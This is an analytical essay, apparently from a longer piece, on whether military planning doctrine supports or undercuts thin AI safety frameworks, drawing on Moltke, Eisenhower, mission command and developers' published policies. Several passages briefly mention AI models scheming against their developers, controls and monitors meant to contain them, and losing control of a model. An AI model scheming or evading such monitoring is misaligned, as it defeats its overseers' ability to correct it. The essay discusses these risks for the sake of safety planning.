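# Military planning doctrine as a model for AI developers' safety planning under uncertainty

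## The case that doctrine supports leaving detailed safety plans unwritten

Armies have warned their officers against trusting plans for at least a century and a half. An AI developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) could cite those warnings if asked why its safety framework, the published policy that links dangerous capabilities to safeguards, contains so little about what the company would do when a safeguard fails. The company might answer that nobody can honestly write such a plan, and that soldiers learned this from hard experience and found something better to do instead.

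The argument for leaving detailed plans unwritten is that, past a certain point, events depend on facts that do not exist yet. Detailed plans for anything beyond that point will mostly be wrong, and people who feel bound by them will do worse than people who respond to the situation they face. So an organisation should write down its purpose and its limits, prepare good people, and leave the rest open. Respected military sources support each step, though some support it less strongly when read beyond their famous lines.

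### Moltke on first contact

Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, wrote in his 1871 essay "On Strategy" that no plan of operations "extends with any certainty beyond the first contact with the main ..." (in the English translation on the quotation site WIST). The popular version, "No plan survives contact with the enemy", is a less careful paraphrase. Moltke reasoned that a battle, won or lost, changes the situation so much that no one can foresee what follows, and that its result becomes the basis for new decisions. He added that only a layman would see a campaign as the strict execution of an idea settled in every detail beforehand.

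Moltke's point is that planners cannot know what situations the later parts of a plan will have to address. This is a better argument than the slogan that no plan survives contact with the enemy, which makes plans sound fragile and so invites planners to build sturdier ones. A staff that plans the fourth battle has to assume the results of the first three. If each could end in victory, defeat or stalemate, the fourth battle already has 27 possible starting points, and that count leaves out everything else a battle changes, such as who is still alive, which roads are open and which allies are still willing to fight.

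In the AI version of this argument, models take the place of battles. A developer trains, tests and releases a model, and finds out what people do with it and what it does by itself. Those findings change what the developer should do about the next model. A detailed plan written today for the model after next would have to guess at all of them.

Moltke exempted one part of war from his maxim. According to the U.S. Army's manual on command, *Mission Command* (2019), he thought that calculation could settle the initial mobilisation and concentration of forces, and that certainty ended only after that. An AI developer can likewise decide, before it deals with any outsiders, who may open the files that hold a trained model, which tests come before a release, and who has the authority to halt a training run. Moltke's maxim gives no excuse for leaving these decisions vague. It applies afterwards,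 when attackers, customers, rival companies and the model itself begin to act in ways that nobody chose. A sensible defender of thin plans concedes that preparations should be planned in detail and argues only that responses to surprises should not be.

### Eisenhower's maps

Dwight Eisenhower put the point more memorably as US President, in a speech to the National Defense Executive Reserve Conference that The American Presidency Project dates to 14 November 1957. A former planner writing in Joint Force Quarterly, the journal of the US National Defense University, describes the audience as business leaders, which makes it easier to apply the saying to companies.

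The blog post *the next hurricane harvey* (Necessary Facts, 2018) reproduces a story Eisenhower told about maps. Before the United States entered the First World War, the Army's staff college at Leavenworth set its exercises on maps of Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne, since those were the maps available. A group of reformers, whom Eisenhower called "young Turks", thought this was silly and wanted American officers to practise on ground where their army might fight. The college got maps of Leavenworth and of Gettysburg, Pennsylvania, and about two years later the Army was fighting in Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne.

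Eisenhower said he had heard long ago in the Army that "plans are worthless, but planning is everything." An emergency is by definition unexpected, so it will not happen the way anyone plans it.

This example would appeal to a defender of thin plans. The reformers made a reasonable forecast on the information they had, and events refuted it almost at once. Yet the years of exercises were presumably still useful to the officers who went to France. The planner in Joint Force Quarterly concludes that Eisenhower valued the skills the officers built up more than the plans they produced. The planner told his own team that a plan only reflects the information available when it is written.

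However, the college already had the right maps, and it put them away because a war in Alsace-Lorraine seemed far-fetched. (Eisenhower blamed young reformers for the change, whereas in the Joint Force Quarterly version the officers' superiors ordered it, but the mistake is the same.) The bad forecast in Eisenhower's example was about what was not worth preparing for, which should trouble anyone tempted to drop a safety scenario because it seems improbable.

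In the longer extract reproduced in Shtar's *Plans Are Worthless, But Planning is Everything*, Eisenhower goes on to advise his listeners that when an emergency comes, they should first take every plan off the shelf, throw them all "out the window" and start again. But he warned that people who have not been planning cannot even get to work, "intelligently at least". The reason to plan, he said, is to stay "steeped in the character of the problem" that you may one day have to help solve. Quote Investigator's *Plans Are Worthless, But Planning Is Everything* (2020) records that the New York Times carried his remarks about the window and about not having planned. The Wall Street Journal reported that some of his listeners reacted as if he were talking in riddles.

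An older version of the saying is narrower. Quote Investigator found a 1950 letter to an American diplomat in which Eisenhower credited "a very successful soldier" with the remark that "peace-time plans are of no particular value, but peace-time planning is indispensable". That remark is about peacetime plans, and it does not obviously apply to a plan that a staff writes during a crisis or the week before one. Churchill similarly wrote that the best generals arrive at the results of planning without being tied to plans.

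The passage as a whole supports treating plans as disposable, judging an organisation by whether its people know the problem, and giving them permission to discard the document when it is wrong. It does not support going without written plans. Eisenhower took for granted a full shelf of plans, which had to be written before anyone could throw them out of the window. It is also hard to imagine a staff planning seriously for months without putting anything on paper.

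Plans in Eisenhower's sense need not bind anybody, and he did not suggest that planners should publish them. A developer could therefore reasonably say that its staff plan all the time, that the details are in internal drafts that change every month, and that turning any one draft into a public promise would miss the point of planning. But outsiders cannot distinguish a company whose staff know the problem well from one that never started planning, so only insiders can tell whether the company passes Eisenhower's own test of having been planning.

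People seem to have been quoting only half the saying for a long time. A writer in Small Wars Journal observes that the US Army's formal schooling professes to value planning highly, while the Army's popular culture does not.

### Mission command

If AI developers leave out the detailed plan, they need something in its place, or the argument for leaving it out is only an excuse. Armies use mission command, in which superiors set the purpose and the limits, and subordinates decide how to act.

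The case for leaving detailed safety plans unwritten rests on old military warnings against detailed orders. In its Field Service Regulation of 1905, which it still quotes, the U.S. Army told commanders to avoid detailed instructions when an order would take a long time to arrive and things might change on the way, or when subordinates might have to carry it out in circumstances its writer could not completely forecast. In those cases, commanders were to send guidance that would "lay stress upon the object to be attained, and leave open the means". Both conditions hold for a safety framework, which governs decisions a year later about models that nobody had trained when it was written.

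The modern U.S. Army regards war as inherently chaotic and uncertain. It borrows the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's picture of commanders acting in a fog of uncertain information, and it holds that friction (the obstacles that make even simple tasks difficult) is always present on every side. No plan can account for every possibility, and most plans have to change quickly once the fighting starts. No single person knows enough to make every important decision, and even someone who did couldn't keep up with the number of decisions. People closer to events usually understand them better. The Army therefore wants a method that allows for unpredictability instead of trying to impose perfect order.

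*Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics", came from Prussia. After Napoleon beat the Prussian army at Jena in 1806, reformers including Gerhard von Scharnhorst and August von Gneisenau, and later Moltke, looked for a way to run large armies over wide battlefields. They concluded that field commanders often knew more about a battle than the general staff did and needed authority to respond to unforeseen events. The German drill regulation of 1888 made the idea official after decades of argument and wars against Denmark, Austria and France. A commander gave a subordinate a clear goal, the resources to reach it and a deadline, and the subordinate chose the method. The subordinate could go against earlier instructions if the situation called for it and the action served the superior's aim.

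The U.S. Army breaks the modern version into seven principles, three of which describe the people. The first is competence, which comes from repeated, realistic training. Commanders keep reassessing it because it determines how much they can safely delegate. The second is mutual trust between commanders and subordinates. A subordinate will act on her own judgement only if she believes her commander will stand by the outcome, and the Army says there are few shortcuts to building that trust. The third is a shared understanding of the situation, the purpose and the problems. Two officers may still reach different solutions, since agreement on the outcome matters more than agreement on the method. Shared understanding decays, so commanders have to keep renewing it.

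Two more principles concern what to write down. Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and the conditions that should hold when it ends, so that people can act sensibly once the plan no longer fits. The Army thinks a statement longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long, and that soldiers two levels down should be able to remember the intent. Field Marshal William Slim, who commanded British forces in Burma, recalled that he never drafted a whole operation order during the war but always wrote the paragraph on intention himself. Mission orders, the second principle, emphasise the results to achieve and leave out how to achieve them.

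The remaining two are disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. A subordinate who finds that the orders no longer make sense has a duty to act within the commander's intent. The commander accepts the risk of letting her do so. He is also supposed to reduce that risk as much as possible beforehand by limiting the number of tasks he gives her and supplying enough people, material, information and time. He remains responsible even when he delegates authority.

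A mission order states the mission, which units belong to whom, the commander's intent, a concept of how the operation should run, each unit's tasks and the reason for each, and the minimum of coordinating instructions. It omits the method, anything that standing procedures already cover, and a list of everything a unit might have to do. The right amount of detail depends on the operation. In an air assault, the flight and the landing need exact timing, while the manoeuvre on the ground afterwards needs much less.

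The U.S. Army's favourite illustration is a letter of 4 April 1864 in which Ulysses S. Grant told William T. Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and get as far into the enemy's country as he could, damaging its resources for war. Grant declined to lay down a plan of campaign. He would describe the work and "leave you free to execute it in your own way". For a company facing events it cannot foresee, this looks like a real alternative to detailed contingency plans. The company would state what must not happen and who decides, hire people who understand why, and trust them.

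The preconditions are demanding, and they weaken the argument. According to the U.S. Army, how much freedom a commander gives should depend on the level of risk, the need for units to act in step, the amount of legal and ethical ambiguity, and the unit's training and trust. Commanders should give as much freedom as acceptable risk allows. If a developer found that a model already in use was far more dangerous than its tests had shown, security staff, engineers, lawyers, cloud partners and the chief executive would all have to act in the right order within hours. That looks much more like the landing phase of an air assault, which the Army plans in detail, than like a pursuit across open country.

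Even armies find delegation hard. The Army admits at the start of its 2019 manual that the previous edition had muddled its central term. It had used "mission command" for a philosophy, a set of functions, and a system of equipment and people. It had also replaced the phrase "command and control" with "mission command", and in practice the two often meant the same thing. Different generations of leaders came to expect different things of mission command, and the Army concluded that it had accidentally eroded the idea. It brought "command and control" back. The Army has staff colleges, common doctrine and a promotion system built around habits of delegation. A company that has grown from a few hundred people to several thousand in a few years is unlikely to find delegation any easier.

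### The developers' own reasons

Developers have given their own reasons for not planning too far ahead, some of which sound a lot like Moltke's. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists "embracing uncertainty" first among the principles behind the company's safety work. OpenAI explains that it used to picture artificial general intelligence as a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. On that view, the only way to prepare for it was to practice by treating early systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to warrant, which is why OpenAI at first held back GPT-2, an early language model, over worries about malicious use.

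OpenAI now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and it concludes that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. It calls this iterative deployment. "Instead of working backward from hypothetical end states, we move forward taking incremental steps," it writes, with measurement and testing along the way. It also says it designed its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, to be revised so that it would not keep requiring obsolete safety methods.

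OpenAI's argument for learning from each model is close to Moltke's rule that each result becomes the base for the next decision, but the two start from nearly opposite premises. Moltke thought it pointless to plan past the first battle because a battle changes almost everything. OpenAI thinks it worthwhile to learn from today's model because it expects the next one to change much less. If OpenAI is right that progress is continuous, the future resembles the present closely enough to allow somewhat longer plans. If Moltke's picture fits AI better, short plans make sense, but lessons from the last model are worth less. A defender of thin plans therefore cannot rely fully on both arguments. OpenAI does hedge, calling insights from earlier models useful but not definitive for later ones.

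Holden Karnofsky made a more careful argument in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year and led the work on the new version, but he gave his reasons on his own behalf, not the company's. The old policy had led many people to believe that Anthropic had promised to pause, alone if necessary, whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Karnofsky did not think anyone should try to preserve such a promise.

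In his view, a commitment makes the wrong thing harder to do later if the people who wrote it foresaw the future well, and the right thing harder if they did not. So a company should make fewer commitments the less sure it is that it can describe one that will turn out well. He thinks a unilateral pause is a particularly bad thing to commit to, because whether it would help depends on the political climate, what evidence the company could show and who would find that evidence convincing. He has very little confidence that he could turn all this into definite conditions beforehand. He thinks a pause could be right in various future circumstances, but that nobody can yet write a good rule for recognising them.

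Part of the difficulty is that evidence of danger arrives slowly. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections, which it calls ASL-3, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, after a good deal of work that included a randomised controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls the space in between a grey zone and expects companies to spend a long time in it. A contingency plan of the form "when the model becomes dangerous, do the following" needs a starting point, and in the grey zone there may not be one.

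His other reason has no counterpart in Moltke and may be the AI side's best contribution. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed the next threshold would in effect have obliged Anthropic to stop or slow down. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure within the company to conclude that no model had. He did not think anyone had made an unreasonable call, but he disliked the pressure. A plan that attaches a severe penalty to an honest report can distort the reports meant to trigger it. An army would have the same trouble if a scout's sighting of the enemy automatically ended the campaign.

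Karnofsky's account also includes evidence for writing plans down. He believes Anthropic would not have reached its level of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into dropping its safeguards) without the written ASL-3 target, because people across the company with other priorities knew that the leadership had publicly declared the goal. He also keeps a private document on the circumstances that he thinks would call for a unilateral pause. He objects to binding the company to such plans rather than to writing them down.

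Neither OpenAI nor Karnofsky mentions Moltke, Eisenhower, mission command or armies. The argument that joins their reasons to military doctrine is a reconstruction, unless a developer turns out to have made the link itself. It is still a fair one, because the developers explain how a detailed promise can distort judgement inside a company, and the soldiers describe in working detail what to do without one.

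### Two objections

*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* objects to all of this. It was written by an author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its warnings about superintelligent AI, for a series whose contributors do not claim to speak for the whole institute. The author agrees with OpenAI that the future of AI is deeply uncertain but draws the opposite conclusion. The author argues that the most important uncertainty is whether AI will cause human extinction, and that if there is a decent chance it will, developers should wait until they know how to build it without that result. In the author's view, being scientific does not require running an experiment that will probably kill everyone. The author compares OpenAI's language to a 1954 tobacco industry advertisement and a 1997 Mobil Oil advertisement, in which the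 advertisers pointed to unsettled science and carried on.

The MIRI author also makes a more specific charge about the burden of proof. OpenAI believes that more capable AI can help make AI safe, and it concedes that this is "not yet proven". The author worries that the capability needed to do this may lie very close to the capability needed to cause a catastrophe, and that nobody knows where either threshold is. The author holds that a company in that position has to show that its course is safe, and cannot ask everyone else to show that it is dangerous. The author is also unconvinced by the appeal to continuity. OpenAI expects the world after artificial general intelligence to differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s, with the change starting within a few years, and the author objects that being able to predict an upheaval of that size does not make it manageable.

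The objection is decisive against one use of the case for thin plans, which is to offer "no plan survives contact" as a reason to build a dangerous system. Moltke wrote about how to fight, and in the U.S. Army's account national authorities set the political purpose that every operation serves. A maxim about campaign plans therefore can't settle whether a country should go to war or whether a company should build such a system.

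Defenders can answer the claim that waiting is safer with Karnofsky's argument about rivals. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat one developer's pause as an opportunity, and that a pause today would make the company look deluded without influencing governments. Pausing alone would also have unpredictable results. The MIRI author would presumably answer that this shows why everyone should stop, and does say that there are other paths besides never building superintelligence and building it as fast as possible. Military doctrine does not settle this dispute, which depends on politics.

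The objection does show where improvisation stops being sensible. Moltke's army could lose its first engagement, look at what was left and plan again, and iterative deployment likewise needs mistakes that a company can survive and study. Many AI failures are like that. If users find a new jailbreak, the developer can patch it, and a rigid plan written a year earlier might only get in the way. If a mistake would be final, there is no next decision to leave open, and the argument for deferring the detail has nothing left to work with. (Someone who accepts every word of the objection may still not want a long plan, of course. "Do not build it yet" is about as short as safety plans get.)

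The other objection is that a mission order is itself a written plan. It names a purpose, sets limits, assigns tasks to particular units and specifies the coordination that must not fail. According to the U.S. Army, commander's intent sets the limits within which subordinates may use their initiative, and commanders decide beforehand which decisions to keep for themselves. Even the map that goes with the order is marked with checkpoints and lines, so that people who have to depart from the order can still tell each other where they are. In his famous letter, Grant left the method to Sherman but then wrote, "Submit to me, however, as early as you can, your plan of operation." Sherman set out his plan in a reply dated six days later.

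A defender can accept most of this. On this view, the safety framework is the mission order. It states the purpose and a few firm limits, and the people who run security, testing and deployment work out the methods. Readers should not expect to find those methods in the public document, just as they would not expect Grant's letter to set out Sherman's marching routes. This is the most defensible form of the case, and it seems right as a justification for keeping the top-level document short.

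But under mission command, somebody below still has to have the detailed plan that the short document leaves out, and somebody above has to read it. In 1864 that reader was Grant. For a company that writes its own framework, it would have to be the board, an outside reviewer or a regulator, and a defender who relies on mission command should say who that is. A developer can claim the doctrine's support for a thin public policy only if it has detailed internal plans and shows them to such a reader.

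The U.S. Army also says that successful senior commanders leave the details of current operations to subordinates and use the time this saves to develop branches and sequels. A branch is an alternative prepared in advance in case an anticipated event upsets the operation, and a sequel is a plan for what follows the operation, whether it succeeds or fails. The higher a commander's rank, the more of their time the Army wants them to spend on these plans.

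## The case that doctrine requires written branches

A developer that uses mission command to justify a thin safety framework takes on the work that mission command leaves to senior commanders, much of which is preparing branches. Critics of the developers rarely put their complaint in military terms, but it fits the doctrine well. Their argument is roughly as follows, with the status of each step in brackets.

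1. Nobody can plan without treating some uncertain things as true. Planners write these planning assumptions down and try to confirm or disprove them. (Doctrine.)
2. If an assumption may fail, and its failure would upset the operation, the staff prepares a branch beforehand. More uncertainty therefore calls for more alternatives. (The first sentence is doctrine, and the second is a fair reading of it.)
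3. A usable branch needs an assumption that may fail, an indicator that would show it failing, a decision point (the time or place at which someone has to choose between the original plan and the branch) and a named person who decides. (Armies use all four, but treating them as a minimum is an inference.)
4. AI developers expect surprises. (They say so themselves.)
5. A developer therefore owes written branches for the main assumptions behind its safety plan. (Inference.)
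6. Planners should reject a course of action whose cost and risk are out of proportion to the gain. US planners call this the acceptability test. (Doctrine.)
7. A course of action fails that test if its worst outcome is a catastrophe and nobody has an acceptable branch for it. (Inference.)

A river crossing shows why a branch needs all four parts. A division plans to cross by a bridge that it assumes will still be standing. Its branch is to cross at a ford upstream instead. The indicator is a report from a patrol sent ahead. The decision point is the last crossroads from which the column can reach the ford before dark, and the divisional commander chooses the route there. Without the patrol, the commander won't learn in time whether the bridge is standing. If nobody has marked the crossroads, he may wait until he can see the river, when it is too late to reach the ford before dark.

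Timing matters as much for a company. If a response takes five weeks to carry out and the harm would occur in ten, the company has to decide by the fifth week. An indicator that appears in the eighth week comes too late, however accurate it is.

Military staffs treat uncertainty as a reason to prepare for more than one future, whereas a defender of thin plans treats it as a reason to write less. Staffs work out the enemy's most likely and most dangerous courses of action, and they want a response to the dangerous one even if they think it improbable. They need not plan for all 27 starting points that three battles can produce. Ten uncertain assumptions can hold or fail in 1,024 combinations, but a staff that prepares for one failure at a time needs at most ten branches. That staff has nothing ready, however, if several assumptions fail together.

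A military staff has a duty to give its commander branches, and the commander can send back a plan that lacks them. No field manual gives a private company that duty. Doctrine binds a developer only in that anyone who cites Moltke or Grant for support should accept the rest of what their armies did. Armies also keep their branches secret, so doctrine supports requiring developers to write branches, but requiring them to publish those branches needs a separate argument.

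The acceptability test is also looser than the last step suggests. Commanders sometimes accept a course of action with a terrible worst case and no way back, such as an amphibious landing, because they think the gain is worth it. So a missing branch doesn't automatically disqualify a plan. But in the U.S. Army, the greater the risk, the more senior the officer who has to accept it. If a developer thinks its models might cause a catastrophe and has no acceptable response ready, the equivalent would be to take the decision to somebody above the company. There is also a moral argument for doing this, probably stronger than the military one, which is that most of the people who would bear the loss do not work at the company and never agreed to the risk.

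Karnofsky's objection to commitments has less force against branches. He objected to promises that would compel a company to act, but a branch leaves the decision open. The commander at the crossroads may read the patrol's report and still carry on to the bridge. Since an honest report of danger would not automatically stop the company, its staff should feel less pressure to slant the report.

His grey zone, where the evidence shows neither safety nor danger, is harder to deal with because an indicator has to be observable. But a loss of confidence is also observable, and it was enough for Anthropic to activate its ASL-3 protections.

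### People who ask developers for plans

In August 2022 OpenAI published its approach to alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI disagreed with the approach, describing it as a variant of using relatively unaligned AI to align AI, but they still wanted to praise OpenAI for having a plan and saying what it was. In December their colleague Rob Bensinger wrote up a challenge to Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their plans too. A plan could be "a branching one, if there are crucial uncertainties you expect to resolve later". Yudkowsky had the impression that neither company had a plan, even a secret one.

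MIRI argued that writing a plan forces a project to state its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice that two of them conflict or work out what else has to change when one proves false. It did not expect events to follow anybody's plan. It accepted that companies might leave some steps vague, for instance to avoid helping others build more capable systems, but it rejected a plan to build the technology first and be conscientious about safety once it existed.

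A commenter on Bensinger's post would have been very surprised to learn that the companies had done very little strategic thinking, but less surprised to learn that they had no agreed view or clear document. Eisenhower might have excused a company that had thought strategically but had no agreed view or clear document, because its people would at least know the problem. By MIRI's argument, that company would still be in trouble, because nobody can check unwritten assumptions against each other.

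Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, took up the demand two years later in *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025). He argued that models were becoming capable enough that "acting without a clear plan is irresponsible". He thought it plausible that by 2027 an AI could replace a top researcher at a leading developer, and considered even a chance of a little over one in ten reason enough to have a plan. He wanted developers to publish detailed plans, with secrets removed, so that governments, academics and civil society could criticise and improve them. He considered safety frameworks a great step but not detailed enough.

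He then offered his own plan and listed its faults. The plan did not make clear where the risk came from or how much the company would accept. It stacked safeguards without strong evidence that they would not all fail together. It was also inconsistent, because it assumed a company that would not delay by more than three months but required that company to pay extra to keep its models' reasoning readable.

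Hobbhahn's plan contains something close to a doctrinal branch. If developers can read a model's reasoning in plain language, they should rely mainly on monitoring it. If they cannot, they should rely mainly on controls that work even when the model is scheming against them. He also wanted any developer that found its model's reasoning had become unreadable to tell others as soon as possible. The plan therefore has an assumption, an indicator and a response, but it lacks a decision point and does not name who decides. Each could be added in a sentence, but a company would probably find these two the hardest parts to agree on.

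Some AI safety writers criticise developers' plans for being depth-first, meaning that each plan is a chain of steps, each of which works only if some condition holds. If a plan needs eight conditions and each has a 90 per cent chance of holding, independently of the rest, the plan has about a 43 per cent chance of working. A breadth-first plan combines measures that depend on different conditions. Three independent measures, each with a 50 per cent chance of working, give about an 88 per cent chance that at least one works. Google's safety plan of April 2025 has a little of this breadth, because Google aims to stop a model from pursuing harmful goals and, separately, to limit the damage if a model pursues them anyway.

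The arithmetic overstates the benefit of breadth, because safeguards often share a weakness. Three monitors that run on the same underlying model may all miss the same trick. Breadth also differs from branching. Google would run both of its defences at once, as an army posts sentries and lays mines, whereas a branch is carried out only if someone decides to. Simultaneous defences suit failures that nobody would notice in time to make a choice. Some responses, such as withdrawing a model from customers or stopping a training run, are too disruptive to keep in place all the time, so they are better planned as branches.

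People who distrust the developers are not the only ones who want prepared responses. Between June 2025 and February 2026, RAND, a research institute with a long history of work for the US military, ran 26 games in which players had to work out immediate and longer-term responses to a fictional AI crisis. RAND's *Infinite Potential* lists what players thought governments and other institutions would need, including playbooks, which are similar to branches. This does not show that a playbook would work, but it suggests that people who have just had to improvise a response would rather have had one.

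### The Eisenhower saying in arguments about AI

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop. In July 2026 he and five co-authors published a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down. Luisa Rodriguez interviewed him later that month for 80,000 Hours, in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. She asked why the world could not just muddle through, since arms control agreements were built piece by piece over around 40 years in response to particular crises.

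Kokotajlo answered with a version of Eisenhower's saying: "Plans are useless, but planning is indispensable." He expected any success to be "janky", with people figuring things out as they went, but he thought the odds of success would depend heavily on how well people had prepared and how many possibilities they had thought through. He said that no war goes exactly to plan, but nobody wins one without spending a lot of time planning each offensive and each defensive line.

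Moltke could have agreed with the comparison to military offensives, since a general staff plans the next offensive in detail once it knows how the last one ended. The comparison supports constant planning for the next move more than it supports a scenario that runs to 2040. Kokotajlo's point about thinking through different possibilities is the better argument for branches, and it does not depend on the comparison.

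The scenario itself, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also quotes the saying, to introduce a method it calls scenario scrutiny, which means trying to write a detailed and plausible story in which a policy succeeds. It claims that most AI policy proposals fail this test. Armies do something similar when they wargame a course of action before adopting it, and *AI 2040* compares its own work to the US military's gaming of Taiwan scenarios. It also accuses the industry of having convinced itself that it can work out how to control superintelligent AI "on the fly". That is harsh on Karnofsky and OpenAI, who have at least given reasons for deferring some decisions.

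Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, argues in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) against reacting to things as they come up, partly because events may move too fast and partly because nobody can react sensibly without knowing what they are aiming for. In military terms, he wants a statement of the commander's intent before anyone argues about branches. He also cites Milton Friedman's view that political change happens in crises and that the future belongs to whoever has a plausible plan ready. *Being Against Handoverism*, an essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, has a blunter version of the complaint about the companies: "The Plan is No Plan."

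The people who quote Eisenhower in these arguments want more planning, which is a little surprising because the first half of his saying would suit a defender of thin plans. The LessWrong review *plan a by ai 2040* comes closest to arguing the other way, but it echoes Moltke instead. It reminds readers that "this is just a plan" and tells them to expect changes on contact with reality, yet it largely endorses the scenario's advice.

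### Plans A, B, C, D and S

In the scenario, AI is the main issue of the 2028 US election, and the new president has to choose what to do about it. The AI Futures Project sorts the options into five plans.

- Under Plan D, for "do nothing" or "default", companies race to automate their own research, and the government puts AI systems in charge of more and more in order to beat China.
- Under Plan C, or "burn the lead", the United States adds regulation, but only as much as its lead over China allows. That means a delay of a few months at most.
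- Plan B is Plan C plus an effort to hold back Chinese AI, possibly by sabotage.
- Plan S means "shut it all down".
- Under Plan A, the authors' choice, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down. Each can check what the other is doing, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

Most of these are rival base plans, a base plan being the course that planners intend to follow if their main assumptions hold. Military staffs draw up several courses of action before an operation, and US doctrine requires them to differ in substance. The commander picks one as the base plan, and the staff then writes branches for it. The president in the scenario is still choosing a base plan. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, seems to see the wider field in the same way. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026), he calls for "competing concrete scenarios" and complains that nobody has publicly gamed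 out other proposals in nearly as much depth, so they may contain unnoticed contradictions.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a president could lead with Plan B, C or D, or could negotiate first and keep one of them as "the backup if the negotiations fail". As backups, they start to look like branches from an attempt at Plan A, which assumes that China will agree to a deal. But they lack a way to tell when the talks have failed and a date by which the president has to give up on them. In the team's short scenarios for these plans, the talks collapse because Washington will not let China verify American compliance. This makes for an awkward indicator, because the president has to notice the failure of an assumption that he himself caused to fail.

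A backup also has to be usable when the time comes. Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* summarises and disputes Alexander's argument against SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), the view that safety-minded companies and their employees should simply stop work and say why. Alexander thinks people should push for a global pause while preparing for a world without one. He worries that SURA would make a pause more likely but weaken the fallback, because the companies still racing would have fewer people who cared about safety. Mowshowitz thinks that people who quit and raise the alarm obviously do some good. Whether or not Alexander is right about SURA, a commander would recognise the risk that a base plan uses up the reserve its branches depend on.

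The best example of a branch in *AI 2040* is in Plan A. *AI 2040* warns that the deal could break down after years in which both countries had kept building data centres. A new race would then start with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power as the old one, and would go faster. The proposed response is to arrange beforehand for everything built after the deal to be destroyed if the deal breaks down. Each country could hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres. Or the United States could build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where a rival could destroy the buildings without killing anyone or starting a world war.

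This branch has an assumption (the deal holds), indicators (the inspections that the deal provides for) and a response with an obvious owner in each capital. It also shows that branches can be expensive, because the building in Mongolia has to be done before the deal collapses. Plan A as a whole also needs work in advance. Alexander estimates that the technology for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to get ready, so a president who wanted a verified deal in 2029 would need someone to start on it by 2027 or 2028.

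Another branch in Plan A is weaker. If researchers have not worked out how to make superintelligence safe, the plan allows the pause to go on indefinitely. But Plan A also says the deal may not last, and gives this as one reason for wanting superintelligence within a decade or two. Alexander points out that New START, the last US–Russian nuclear arms treaty, has expired, and that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. He also says a country hiding 1.5 per cent of its AI chips might reach an intelligence explosion, a runaway in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, in over a decade. The branch for failed safety research therefore relies on the deal lasting longer than its designers expect, a flaw that would lead a military staff officer to send the draft back.

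The odds that Kokotajlo and his co-authors give make the branches more important than the base plan. They put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if it happens. Yet Plan A has a year-by-year narrative and more than a dozen supplements, while the other plans have short scenarios. Their reason is that someone should describe a good outcome even if few people will listen. Kokotajlo told Axios, for *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, that they still think it is good "to recommend what would actually be good". That is a reasonable choice for advocates, but a military staff that gave its preferred plan at most a one-in-five chance would spend most of its time planning for the cases where it didn't happen.

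These five are also plans for governments. A developer would have a different job under each, and none specifies what the developer should do if its own safeguards fail next month.

### Whether written branches are only guesses

Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares Plan A to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz collects objections to the plan, including "Also you made it up." He replies, in part, that anyone who thinks Plan A is impossible should start working on an alternative.

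The objection is partly right about *AI 2040*. *AI 2040* recommends adopting Plan A but presents what follows in the story as a prediction. Its statement that only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037 is therefore a forecast, and a more detailed one than anyone's knowledge justifies. The arrangement for destroying data centres would be worth having whether the true figure was 8 per cent or 60.

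A branch states what people will do if something happens. They can write one for an event they think is unlikely, just as a hospital can keep a generator without predicting a power cut. They also do not need to know what would cause the event. A developer can prepare for losing control of a model without knowing whether the cause will be a thief, a careless engineer or the model itself, as long as the first few hours of the response would be much the same.

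Writing a branch involves some guessing, because the writer has to believe that the response will help. Karnofsky has doubts of this kind about a unilateral pause. But a company that shares them can still write down who would have the authority to order a pause and find out how long one would take to carry out.

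## The case that military planning is a poor model for AI developers

An AI developer's position differs from an army's in several ways. One is that a developer preparing for its safety plan to fail often doesn't know whether its fallback works, whereas a hospital that buys a generator knows that generators work.

This section partly reconstructs the case against the comparison. Researchers who study AI emergencies have made most of the points, but they rarely set out to criticise military planning, and some want to borrow from it. Each difference between armies and developers has to be assessed separately, because it can weaken the argument that developers should write branches (contingency plans), the excuse for having none, or both.

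### Methods and mistakes

A division that finds its bridge destroyed can use a ford, boats or a portable bridge, all of which armies have used before. No method of controlling an AI far more capable than today's has a similar record. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, finds little scientific consensus on how hard the problem is, and cites Anthropic's view that it could be anything from very easy to impossible. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* reports the same lack of consensus on how to manage extreme risks. Neither paper draws the contrast with armies, but it follows from what they say. A branch that calls for switching to another alignment method if the first one fails is useless unless another method exists.

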